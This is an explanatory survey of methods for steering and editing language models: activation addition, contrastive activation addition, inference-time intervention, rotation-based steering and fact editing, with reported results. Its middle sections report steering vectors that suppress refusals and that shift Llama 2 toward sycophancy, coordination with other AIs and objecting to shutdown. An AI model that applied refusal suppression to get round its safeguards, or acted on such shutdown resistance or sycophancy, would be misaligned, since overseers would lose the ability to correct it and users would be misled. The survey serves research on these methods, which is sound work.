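# Steering and Editing Dense Language Models: Activation Addition, Inference-Time Intervention, Representation Engineering and Causal Tracing

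## What is a dense transformer, and where can it be changed?

Steering and editing change what a trained language model writes without retraining it. Steering adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it runs. Editing changes some of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact. Most of this work builds on four methods from 2022 and 2023. Three of them, activation addition, inference-time intervention and representation engineering, are steering methods. The fourth, causal tracing, searches for the place where a model recalls a fact. Its inventors paired it with an editing method called ROME, which they later extended to thousands of facts at once under the name MEMIT. The original experiments used dense transformers, in which every token of text passes through all the weights of every layer. Many leading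 open models of 2026 are no longer dense, which matters more for editing than for steering.

### One prompt, layer by layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should continue with "Seattle". Their main test model, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion weights. It is tiny by current standards, but the layout of dense transformers has changed little since.

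The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Needle" becomes two tokens, "Need" and "le". For each token the model looks up a vector, 1,600 numbers long in GPT-2 XL, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum starts the residual stream, the running vector that each token position carries through the network. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, and each layer adds two things to it:

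h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream at one token position after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the output of its MLP (the feed-forward part). Any such vector the model computes at one layer and position is called an activation.

Token positions exchange information only through attention. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each head as projecting the stream into a smaller space, mixing in information from other positions there, and projecting the result back. The layer adds up the outputs of all its heads. In GPT-type models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so "downtown" can receive information from "le" but not the reverse.

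The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the normalised stream by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. ROME rewrites the second matrix because its inventors treat the MLP as a memory that returns stored values for given keys. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "downtown" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Meng and colleagues hypothesise that MLPs in the middle layers add what the model has memorised about the Space Needle at "le", the last token of the name, and that attention in higher layers copies it to "downtown".

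Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers. A vector added at layer 20 therefore remains in the stream to the end unless later layers cancel it. It also enters the input of every later attention head and MLP, which changes their outputs. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene, but it also makes the full effect of an intervention hard to predict.

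### Concepts as directions

An activation with 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and a direction is a vector along which one can move that point. If a direction w corresponds to positive sentiment, the dot product of an activation with w measures how positive the text is, and adding a multiple of w to the activation should make the model's continuation more positive. In the classic example, the word vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the one for "queen".

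The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store many concepts as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its fixed direction. A "feature" here is any property of the input that the network represents. The paper gives reasons to expect this form, mostly that it suits how networks compute. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a network's computation, and a neuron that matches a template naturally gives a larger output for a better match. A later layer can also pick out a feature stored along a direction in one step, while a non-linear code would take several.

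*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects considerable evidence for linear representations of particular concepts, such as sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. It also shows that the results depend heavily on choosing the right concept. In a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello, linear probes (linear classifiers trained on activations) could tell black discs from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When researchers instead trained the probes to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%.

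As counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues list models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. One study found no linear representation of relations between things that training text seldom mentions together, such as a company and its chief executive. The best-known mathematical arguments for the hypothesis apply only to the last layer, just before the output, but the steering effects that the survey reports for sentiment and toxicity peak in the middle layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear "almost certainly false" for transformers, though many features are close enough to linear over a useful range.

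Steering requires only that the target concept be roughly linear in the given model at the layer where the operator intervenes, so it does not depend on the strong claim. Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis can be tested only in this specific form, and that success with one concept or model is weak evidence of success with another.

### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably has to represent far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with n.

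Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the network kept all five, with their directions spread out as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if each direction has length one, a feature present at full strength also registers as about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A non-linear step can filter out much of this interference as long as few features are present at once.

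*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how wide a layer must be to store m features when at most k of them are present in any one text. With a non-linear decoder, a width of about k·log(m/k) is enough. If a linear probe has to read every feature, the required width grows roughly with k² but only logarithmically with m, so a layer can still store exponentially many features relative to its width.

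Their proof also distinguishes the direction that writes a feature into the activation from the direction that best reads it out. Linear reading requires only that the probe for "cat" be nearly perpendicular to the direction that writes "happy", but the directions that write "cat" and "happy" may overlap. A direction that detects a concept very well may therefore be a poor one to steer along.

It is less clear how well this picture fits real language models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that nobody knows the true features of a trained network, so researchers have to estimate them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. On several standard tests, some autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well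 as fully trained ones, which suggests that the tests are weak evidence of what the model being studied represents.

Superposition matters for steering mainly because it can cause side effects. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, warn that steering one concept can shift others that overlap with it, and that simultaneous interventions may amplify or cancel one another. Operators usually compute a steering direction by comparing activations on contrasting examples, and Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, note that the direction can also pick up whatever else differs between those examples. If the truthful examples are also longer, for instance, the "truth" direction will partly represent length.

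### Changing the run or changing the weights

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, scales it. The model's weights don't change. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly defines activation steering as a change to the residual stream while the model runs with fixed parameters. The operator can change α between requests, or set it to zero to restore the original model.

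Editing replaces a weight matrix W with W + Δ. The change applies to every later prompt from every user and is included in any copy of the edited model file. It needs no extra code at run time, but undoing it requires a copy of the old weights or of Δ. The distinction between steering and editing is not sharp, since adding the same vector at every token position is equivalent to adding a constant term to the layer, which an operator could save with the weights. In ordinary use, though, the methods divide as follows.

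| Method | What it looks for | What it alters | Does the change persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | A direction between two contrasting prompts | The residual stream, usually at one layer | No |
| Inference-time intervention | Attention heads whose activations separate true answers from false ones | The outputs of those heads | No |
| Representation engineering | A direction for a broad concept such as honesty | Usually the residual stream, at several layers | Usually not |
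| Causal tracing, with ROME or MEMIT | The layer and token position where the model recalls a fact | Tracing: activations, during the test only. ROME: one MLP matrix. MEMIT: MLP matrices in several layers | Only the edit |

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with a pool of MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The router takes the dot product of the token's vector with one learned vector per expert, keeps the highest-scoring experts, and turns their scores into weights that sum to one. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so it activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs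 via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 among the leading models built this way.

In a dense model, every mention of the Space Needle passes through the same MLP matrix at a given layer, so changing what this matrix returns for "Space Needle" may change the answer everywhere. In a mixture of experts, each expert has its own matrix, and a paraphrase of the prompt may send the token to experts that lack the edit. Even when the edited expert is selected, the other selected experts dilute its contribution. Steering vectors are less affected, because there is still only one residual stream to add them to.

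Locating a fact is also harder in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) corrupted the subject of a prompt and then restored the output of single layers or experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring one expert had about half the effect of restoring its whole layer. In Mixtral, which has 8 experts per layer and uses 2 at a time, restoring the expert they singled out had less effect than restoring the other active one, and only the selected pair stood out from alternatives.

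*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an editor for mixture-of-experts models. Besides computation and dilution, it addresses a subtler problem, which is that an edit in one layer changes the input to later routers, and these may then select different experts even for unrelated text. *MoEEdit* restricts each expert's update to directions that leave its output unchanged on a sample of facts to preserve, and it solves for one expert at a time because solving for all 128 together is impractical. Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B using CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements. The model gave the new answer on 99% of the edited prompts and 94% of paraphrases, and its score on unrelated facts fell only from 84% to 81%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 81% on the edited prompts and 41% on unrelated facts, and in some layers it left only about three of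 the eight selected experts unchanged. The result did not fully carry over to GPT-OSS-20B, where *MoEEdit* scored 44% on paraphrases and fine-tuning scored 58%. Gu and colleagues did not test a direct adaptation of MEMIT, but Maksimov and colleagues built one and found that it lagged well behind, which supports the view that dense-model editors need redesigning for mixture-of-experts models.

Steering can also affect routing, because adding a vector changes the router's input. Even a small change there can select entirely different experts, as *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) points out. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) removed every component of the steering vector that would alter the router's scores. Across six mixture-of-experts models, average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was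 41.0% without steering, 42.2% with ordinary representation engineering and 58.6% with *RARE*. Protecting the routing probably explains only part of the gain, because a simple difference between average activations, with the same protection, reached 46.5%. The rest seems to come from *RARE*'s more elaborate way of computing the vector.

Zhang and colleagues also used their vectors to edit facts in the models. The edited models ranked the new answer above the original in 96% of cases, but the share of neighbouring facts for which they still ranked the original answer higher fell from 85% to 23%.

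## How does activation addition make a steering vector from contrasting prompts?

Before 2023, researchers could already control a language model through its activations, but they had to search for each change by gradient descent. They scored the output, computed which small change to the activations would raise the score, made that change and repeated. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used a small second model to score the text for the wanted property. This model could be as simple as a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier. At every new token, the method took 3 to 10 gradient steps to raise the score, shifting the keys and values that the attention heads had stored for earlier tokens. A penalty for straying from the language model's ordinary predictions kept the text fluent.

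Human readers judged 46.9% of steered samples from a 345-million-weight version of GPT-2 to be on the chosen topic, compared with 11.1% of unsteered samples. Picking the best of several unsteered samples raised that figure to only 15.8%, so shifting the activations was much more effective than filtering the output. Steering slightly lowered the fluency rating, from 3.60 to 3.39 out of 5, and required repeated backward passes through the network for every token.

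Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used gradient descent to find a single vector that would make GPT-2 write a given sentence. They started from a random vector, added it to the activations, and adjusted it to make the target sentence as probable as possible while keeping the model's weights fixed. Vectors added in the middle of the network (layer 6 or 7 of 12) reproduced sentences almost word for word, while those added to the input embeddings or just before the output mostly failed.

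Subramani and colleagues also used these vectors to flip the sentiment of sentences from Yelp reviews. They averaged the vectors of 100 sentences from each class, subtracted one average from the other, and added the difference, scaled by a multiplier, to the vector of a new sentence. With a multiplier of 1, "the taste is excellent!" did not change. At 1.5 it became repetitive text about a bitter taste, and at 2 it became "the taste is unpleasant." Later steering methods kept the subtraction of averages, but this one required a separate optimisation for every sentence.

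### One pair of prompts

Activation addition, or ActAdd, needs no optimisation. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, read the steering vector off the activations that a model produces anyway when it processes two contrasting prompts. The operator goes through six steps:

1. Choose a positive prompt, such as "Love", and a negative one, such as "Hate".
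2. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces on the right until both have the same number of tokens.
3. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer l.
4. Subtract the negative activations from the positive ones, position by position.
5. Multiply the difference by the steering strength c.
6. Run the model on the user's prompt up to layer l, add the result to the first token positions, and let the remaining layers finish as usual.

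In symbols, h' = h + c(h₊ − h₋) at the positions where the operator intervenes. The "steering vector" is a short series of vectors, one for each token of the padded prompts. GPT-2 also receives a start-of-text token before every prompt, and the difference there is zero because the token is the same in both prompts. The generated text comes after the altered positions, so the steering affects it only through attention. Turner and colleagues found that adding the vector at later positions steered more strongly, but altering the last position reliably broke the grammar.

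With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Subtracting a blank space instead of "Hate" left the continuation hostile. The activation for "Love" presumably contains much that any short English word would produce, and subtracting a similar word cancels more of it than subtracting a blank does.

The operator has to find a layer and strength that work by trial and error. For GPT-2 XL, Turner and colleagues usually searched strengths from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24. The love vector worked best at layer 6, and a more abstract vector for conspiracy theories worked best at layer 23. Some of these interventions are very large. For example, "Anger" minus "Calm" worked at layer 20 with a strength of 10, which makes the added vector nearly ten times as long as the activation it is added to. At the positions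 where it is added, the vector mostly overrides what the model had computed from the user's prompt.

### What the tests found

For their main topic test, Turner and colleagues made a vector from "weddings" minus a blank and added it to GPT-2 XL at each layer in turn. The effect was already present at the first layer, peaked at layer 6 and then declined. At the peak, over 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. They had picked a favourable opening, "I went up to my friend and said", to give the model an opportunity to mention weddings.

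Another test measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on sentences from 300,000 web documents. Adding the wedding vector reduced perplexity on wedding-related sentences to 0.875 of its normal value and left it almost unchanged (0.994) on other sentences. The word "bride" became about five times as likely on average. On a set of nearly 30,000 general-knowledge sentences, the vector hardly changed how often the right answer was among the model's top guesses.

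The gains were smaller on toxicity. Turner and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether models produce abusive text, and steered with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. In the table, disfluency is perplexity under a separate model, and relevance is the similarity between the prompt and its continuation.

| Model | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
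| OPT (6.7 billion weights), unsteered | .134 | 8.9 | .369 |
| OPT with ActAdd | .112 | 13.8 | .329 |
| LLaMA-3 (8 billion weights), unsteered | .114 | 6.3 | .391 |
| LLaMA-3 with ActAdd | .108 | 6.7 | .365 |

Steering cut OPT's toxicity by about a sixth, to roughly the level of unsteered LLaMA-3, but made its text noticeably less fluent. On LLaMA-3, toxicity and fluency both fell only slightly. The same vector had a larger effect on sentiment. When LLaMA-3 continued negative film reviews, the share of positive continuations rose from 42% to 67%, but disfluency more than doubled and relevance fell from .426 to .275. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable, because a cheerful continuation of an angry review will differ from it.

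The sample completions in the paper look better than typical results because Turner and colleagues tried prompt pairs until they found ones that worked, then printed the most striking of three completions for each pair. Several of the pairs failed on Llama-1-13B.

### Does the vector only insert a hidden word?

Turner and colleagues tested in two ways whether ActAdd is just a form of prompting. If it is, adding the wedding vector should have the same effect as typing "weddings" in front of the text.

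In one experiment they subtracted the input embedding of "Calm" from that of "Anger", before any layer had processed the words, and added the difference at layer 20. The completions were hardly angrier than usual, whereas the ordinary vector, recorded at layer 20 itself, produced openly abusive text. A vector recorded just before layer 2 had an intermediate effect. They concluded that most of the steering effect comes from the processing in the layers before layer 20. However, activations are much smaller in magnitude in the first layers, so the embedding vector's weaker effect may be partly due to its size.

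The other experiment compared adding the wedding vector with putting the word "wedding" at the start of each sentence. On wedding-related text the two worked about equally well, with perplexity ratios of 0.875 for the vector and 0.890 for the word. On unrelated text the word raised perplexity by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged. This is better evidence that the two mechanisms differ at least partly, though it comes from one topic and one small model.

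Turner and colleagues also tested whether any vector of the same size would have a similar effect. They added random vectors of the same length as the anger vector at strength 1. The completions changed little, even though the random vectors shifted the model's next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. The anger vector's effect therefore seems to come from its direction rather than its size.

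### From one pair to hundreds

The difference between "Love" and "Hate" includes their spelling and frequency as well as their sentiment. Suppose each pair's difference consists of the wanted direction plus unrelated leftovers. If the leftovers vary randomly from pair to pair, averaging the differences over N pairs preserves the direction and shrinks the leftovers roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Averaging does not remove anything that differs in the same way in every pair.

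Contrastive activation addition (CAA) applies this idea to the chat versions of Llama 2. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The positive prompt is this question followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, here willingness to be corrected. The negative prompt is the same question followed by the other letter. For a dataset D of such questions, the steering vector at layer L is

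v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

where p is the question, c₊ and c₋ are the two letters, and a(p, c) is the residual stream at layer L at the position of the letter. This equals the average positive activation minus the average negative one, hence the name difference in means.

A single answer letter can represent a whole behaviour because the model has just read what the letter stands for. When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 continue after a sycophantic answer, it justified that answer, even where it would normally have disagreed. Activations at the letter's position always separate by letter, and from about a third of the way through the network they also separate by behaviour. If the answer matching the behaviour were always (A), the vector would partly encode the letter, so the dataset has to vary which letter marks the matching answer.

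CAA also differs from ActAdd by adding the same vector at every position after the user's prompt, including the text the model generates. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled the vectors for different behaviours to a common length, so that a strength of 1 shifts the activations by the same amount for each.

They used between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour, which may be more than necessary. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found diminishing returns beyond about 160 pairs on Llama 3. In the same experiments, vectors from one pair of general descriptions of a behaviour did not generalise well to the test questions, which supports averaging over several pairs rather than using one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity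 (1 for identical directions) passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The small samples came from the same 500 pairs, so some of this similarity is due to the overlap.

In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors made from more examples could also be used at higher strengths before the quality of the text collapsed, even though the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the sample grew. This suggests that collecting more pairs helps more than looking for extreme ones.

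### Seven behaviours in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested vectors for seven behaviors: coordination with other AI systems, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. They added and subtracted each vector at each layer. The effect was largest around layer 13 for all seven in the 7-billion-weight model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-weight model. A vector recorded at layer 13 also worked at other layers, and even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, possibly because the model had already used the relevant information by then.

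They then combined steering with system prompts, the standing instructions a chat model receives before the conversation. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching each behaviour, over 50 questions they had not used to build the vectors. In the "prompt" columns, the system prompt contains an instruction to show the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
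|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | .20 | .22 | .39 | .34 | .54 |
| Corrigibility | .45 | .57 | .83 | .79 | .93 |
| Hallucination | .42 | .54 | .78 | .52 | .87 |
| Myopic reward | .44 | .49 | .66 | .81 | .94 |
| Survival instinct | .28 | .35 | .63 | .52 | .78 |
| Sycophancy | .56 | .63 | .60 | .67 | .63 |
| Refusal | .56 | .78 | .86 | .95 | .92 |

For five of the seven behaviours, the prompt and the vector worked better together than either did alone. The sycophancy score barely changed, falling slightly whether the vector was added or subtracted. For refusal, the vector worked on its own but slightly reduced the effect of a prompt that already scored close to the maximum.

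The survival row's name is misleading, because a higher score seems to mean less of a survival instinct. The prompt used to elicit this behaviour describes the model as happy to be turned off. In sample answers, adding the vector made Llama 2 accept being unplugged, and subtracting it made the model object.

Multiple-choice scores are also an imperfect guide to what a model writes freely. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate open answers from the 7-billion-parameter model on a scale up to 10. Adding the corrigibility vector raised the rating from 2.82 to 4.70. Adding the refusal vector left the refusal rating at 4.62, although it had raised the probability of choosing the refusing option from .74 to .89. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score from .69 to .62 but raised the rating of open answers from 0.58 to 1.26. With this vector at strength 2, the model enthusiastically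 agreed with a user who proposed eating only dessert.

Panickssery and colleagues checked for damage to general ability using 570 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, with each question cut down to two options. The unsteered 13-billion-weight model gave the right answer an average probability of .63. With steering, the average ranged from .57 to .65, which they describe as no significant effect. That is fair for most of the vectors, but subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average to .57. Because guessing between two options would score .50, this drop removed almost half of the model's margin over chance.

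Difference in means remains a standard method. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses it to build its own vectors, and notes that steering with sparse autoencoders is harder to evaluate and has not shown a clear advantage in comparable settings.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers. Three positive examples give the activations (3, 1), (4, 0) and (2, 2), and their negative partners give (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 3). The positive mean is (3, 1) and the negative mean is (1, 4/3), so the steering vector is

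v = (3, 1) − (1, 4/3) = (2, −1/3)

Individually, the three pairs give the vectors (2, 0), (3, 0) and (1, −1). Using only the third pair would steer the model in a direction about 36 degrees away from the averaged vector.

Suppose a new prompt produces the activation (1, 2). Adding v at strength 1 moves it to (3, 5/3), which is near the positive examples. Adding v at strength 3 moves it to (7, 1). None of the six examples had a first number above 4, so the later layers receive an input unlike any of them. In a real model, this is one plausible reason the text becomes incoherent at high strengths.

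At a given strength, addition also shifts every activation by the same amount, wherever it starts. If the prompt had already produced (3, 1), the average of the positive examples, adding the vector at strength 1 would still move the activation to (5, 2/3).

### Setting the level first

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, address this problem with affine concept editing. Instead of pushing every activation by the same amount, they first bring the behaviour to a fixed baseline and then add the vector:

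h' = h − proj(h) + proj(m₋) + αv

Here proj(h) is the part of h that lies along v, and m₋ is the average negative activation. The first two terms remove whatever amount of the behaviour the activation contains, and the third adds back the amount in an average negative example. For any prompt, the result has the same amount of the behaviour as the negative mean when α = 0, and the same amount as the positive mean when α = 1.

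In the two-dimensional example, α = 1 moves (1, 2) to about (3.11, 1.65), which is close to what addition does. But it leaves (3, 1) unchanged, because that activation already has the level of an average positive example. α = 0 would move (3, 1) to (1, 4/3), the negative mean.

The baseline matters because a neutral activation can have a nonzero component along v. A simpler method, directional ablation, sets that component to zero. In the example, the average negative activation contains about 0.38 times v, so ablation would leave an activation with less of v than an ordinary negative example has. Marshall and colleagues saw this problem in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, where ablation produced gibberish and their own method produced coherent text.

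They tested only refusal, on ten open models. The affine method made refusal depend more on α and less on the prompt than CAA did, but its control was imperfect. For Llama 3 8B, they had to use α values of about −0.5 and 1.5, outside the intended range of 0 to 1, to get nearly the same behaviour on all prompts. They add that an operator who only wants to make a behaviour somewhat more likely may prefer plain addition, because it lets the prompt still influence the behaviour.

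### Rotating instead of adding

Addition changes both the direction and the length of an activation. In the example, strength 3 increases the length of (1, 2) from 2.2 to 7.1. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that it is direction, not length, that matters. Recent models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 rescale each activation to a standard size before every attention and MLP block, so those blocks receive little information about its original length. Activations also grow longer from layer to layer, so a strength that suits one layer may be far too weak or too strong at another.

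Angular Steering therefore rotates the activation and keeps its length. The rotation takes place in a fixed plane with two perpendicular axes, b₁ and b₂. The first axis is a difference in means, taken from the layer whose direction agrees best with those of the other layers. For the second, Vu and Nguyen use the main way in which this direction varies across layers. To steer to an angle θ, they replace the part of the activation in this plane, h_P, with one of the same length that points at θ:

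h' = h − h_P + |h_P| (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

In two dimensions the plane is the whole space. Rotating (1, 2) until it points along v gives about (2.21, −0.37), which has the same length. Addition can't make the activation point exactly along v. The activation starts at an angle of about 73 degrees to v, and a larger strength only brings that angle closer to zero. Negative strengths turn it towards the opposite of v, but it never reaches that direction either. Addition therefore covers less than 180 degrees, while rotation covers the full circle.

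*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows that CAA becomes identical to Spherical Steering, a rotation method, when its strength is set to reach a target alignment with the concept and the activation is then rescaled to its original length.

In one demonstration, Vu and Nguyen steered between sadness and happiness and asked the model how it was feeling. At a rotation of 0 degrees, it answered "nothing left to feel anymore. just numb." At 100 degrees it described a peaceful, sunny day, and at 230 degrees it said it was "absolutely fabulous and full of joy". In their main tests, on refusal, rotation in a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models, so the choice of plane matters.

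When Vu and Nguyen applied rotation and well-tuned addition at all layers to suppress refusals, the two methods scored within two percentage points of each other in all six models. They report that rotation is easier to tune, because the operator chooses one angle between 0 and 360 degrees instead of an unbounded strength for each layer. Two models with about 3 billion weights produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, perhaps because smaller models pack more unrelated features into the same plane. Rotating only the activations that already pointed towards the target feature made the text more coherent. *Selective Steering* (2026) builds on the same rotation and restricts it to selected layers.

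## How does inference-time intervention use linear probes?

Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on questions that people often answer wrongly, and trained linear probes to tell from the model's activations whether a given answer was true. The probes were right about 40 percentage points more often than the model's own answers. Li and colleagues concluded that the model in some sense "knows" true answers that it fails to give. Inference-time intervention (ITI) is their attempt to draw out these answers by shifting the model's activations in the direction of truth.

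The comparison somewhat favors the probes. A probe only has to label a finished answer as true or false, so guessing would score about 50%, while the model has to write a true answer itself.

### TruthfulQA and its scores

The questions came from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark built around common misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories. When asked "What happens if you smash a mirror?", the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, because a model learns them by imitating human text. They tried draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them.

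An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always replying "No comment". Graders therefore also mark whether each answer is informative, and the main score, true*informative, multiplies the two. In the original test, a person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of the questions, and answers that were both true and informative to 87%. The best GPT-3 setup scored 58% and 21%. Li and colleagues used two fine-tuned GPT-3 models as graders. They checked the grades by hand and found them slightly too high for truth and slightly too low for informativeness.

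Many later papers use a multiple-choice version instead. Its MC1 score is the share of questions for which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any false one. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on this version without seeing the questions. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a new version and recommend using only two options per question. Even then, according to *Judging by the cover*, a classifier can tell true answers from false ones by six surface cues, including negations, hedging and length. A probe on activations can presumably use the same cues, so some of its accuracy may reflect how true answers are worded.

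### From probes to a shift

The methods in the previous section change the whole residual stream. ITI instead changes the outputs of a few attention heads, and it uses probes to choose them:

1. Join each TruthfulQA question to each of its reference answers. This gives 5,918 question-answer pairs, each with a label of true or false.
2. Run the model on every pair and record the output of each attention head at the last token. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this gives 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers per pair.
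3. For each head, train a logistic probe on four fifths of the pairs. The probe computes p = sigmoid(w · x), where x is the head's output, w is the probe's learned weights, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is true.
4. Rank the heads by how accurately their probes label the remaining pairs, and keep the top 48.
5. For each of these heads, compute a direction d of length one from the false answers to the true ones (usually the difference in means) and the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along it.
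6. While the model writes its answer, replace x with x + ασd in each chosen head at every new token, where α is the steering strength.

Probe accuracy varied widely across heads. Many heads scored no better than chance, while the best, the 18th head in layer 14, reached 83.3%. The accurate heads were mostly in the early and middle layers. A single probe that used all the heads together reached 84.4%, so the best head alone contained nearly as much usable information as the whole set.

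### What a shift of 15 standard deviations means

Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15 after trying a range of values on a tenth of the questions. As an illustration, imagine a head that outputs only two numbers, with direction d = (0.6, 0.8) and standard deviation σ = 0.5. Along d, suppose true answers average 0.4 and false ones −0.1. For a new token the head outputs (1, −0.5), which lies at 0.2 along d. ITI adds

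15 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.5, 6)

and the output becomes (5.5, 5.5), which lies at 7.7. The shift is 15 times the distance between the average false answer and the average true one. If the head's outputs follow a bell curve, almost all of them lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so the head would never produce such a value by itself.

A shift of 15 standard deviations is less destructive than its size suggests. A real head has 128 dimensions. If its outputs varied equally in all of them, a typical output would lie about √128 ≈ 11 standard deviations from the mean, so a shift of 15 would be only a little larger than the head's ordinary variation. ITI also shifts fewer than 5% of the heads. When Li and colleagues shifted heads by 20 standard deviations in random directions, LLaMA-7B's answers barely changed.

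ITI works better when it shifts only a few heads. In one comparison, shifting the chosen heads scored 42.3% on true*informative, while shifting all heads reached at most 35.4%. Shifting individual activation values chosen from across all heads, instead of whole heads, scored 39.2%. This made more answers true than shifting whole chosen heads did (55.3% against 45.1%), but many answers were uninformative, and the model's predictions on ordinary text changed much more.

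### Results on LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

Li and colleagues also applied ITI to Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the table, few-shot prompting means putting sample questions with true answers in the prompt. KL divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities on ordinary web text move from the original model's, with 0 meaning no change. The researchers used 5% of the questions to find the directions or supply the few-shot examples for LLaMA, and half for Alpaca and Vicuna.

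| Model | True*informative (%) | True (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on true answers | 36.1 | 47.1 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | not given |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | not given |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 0 |
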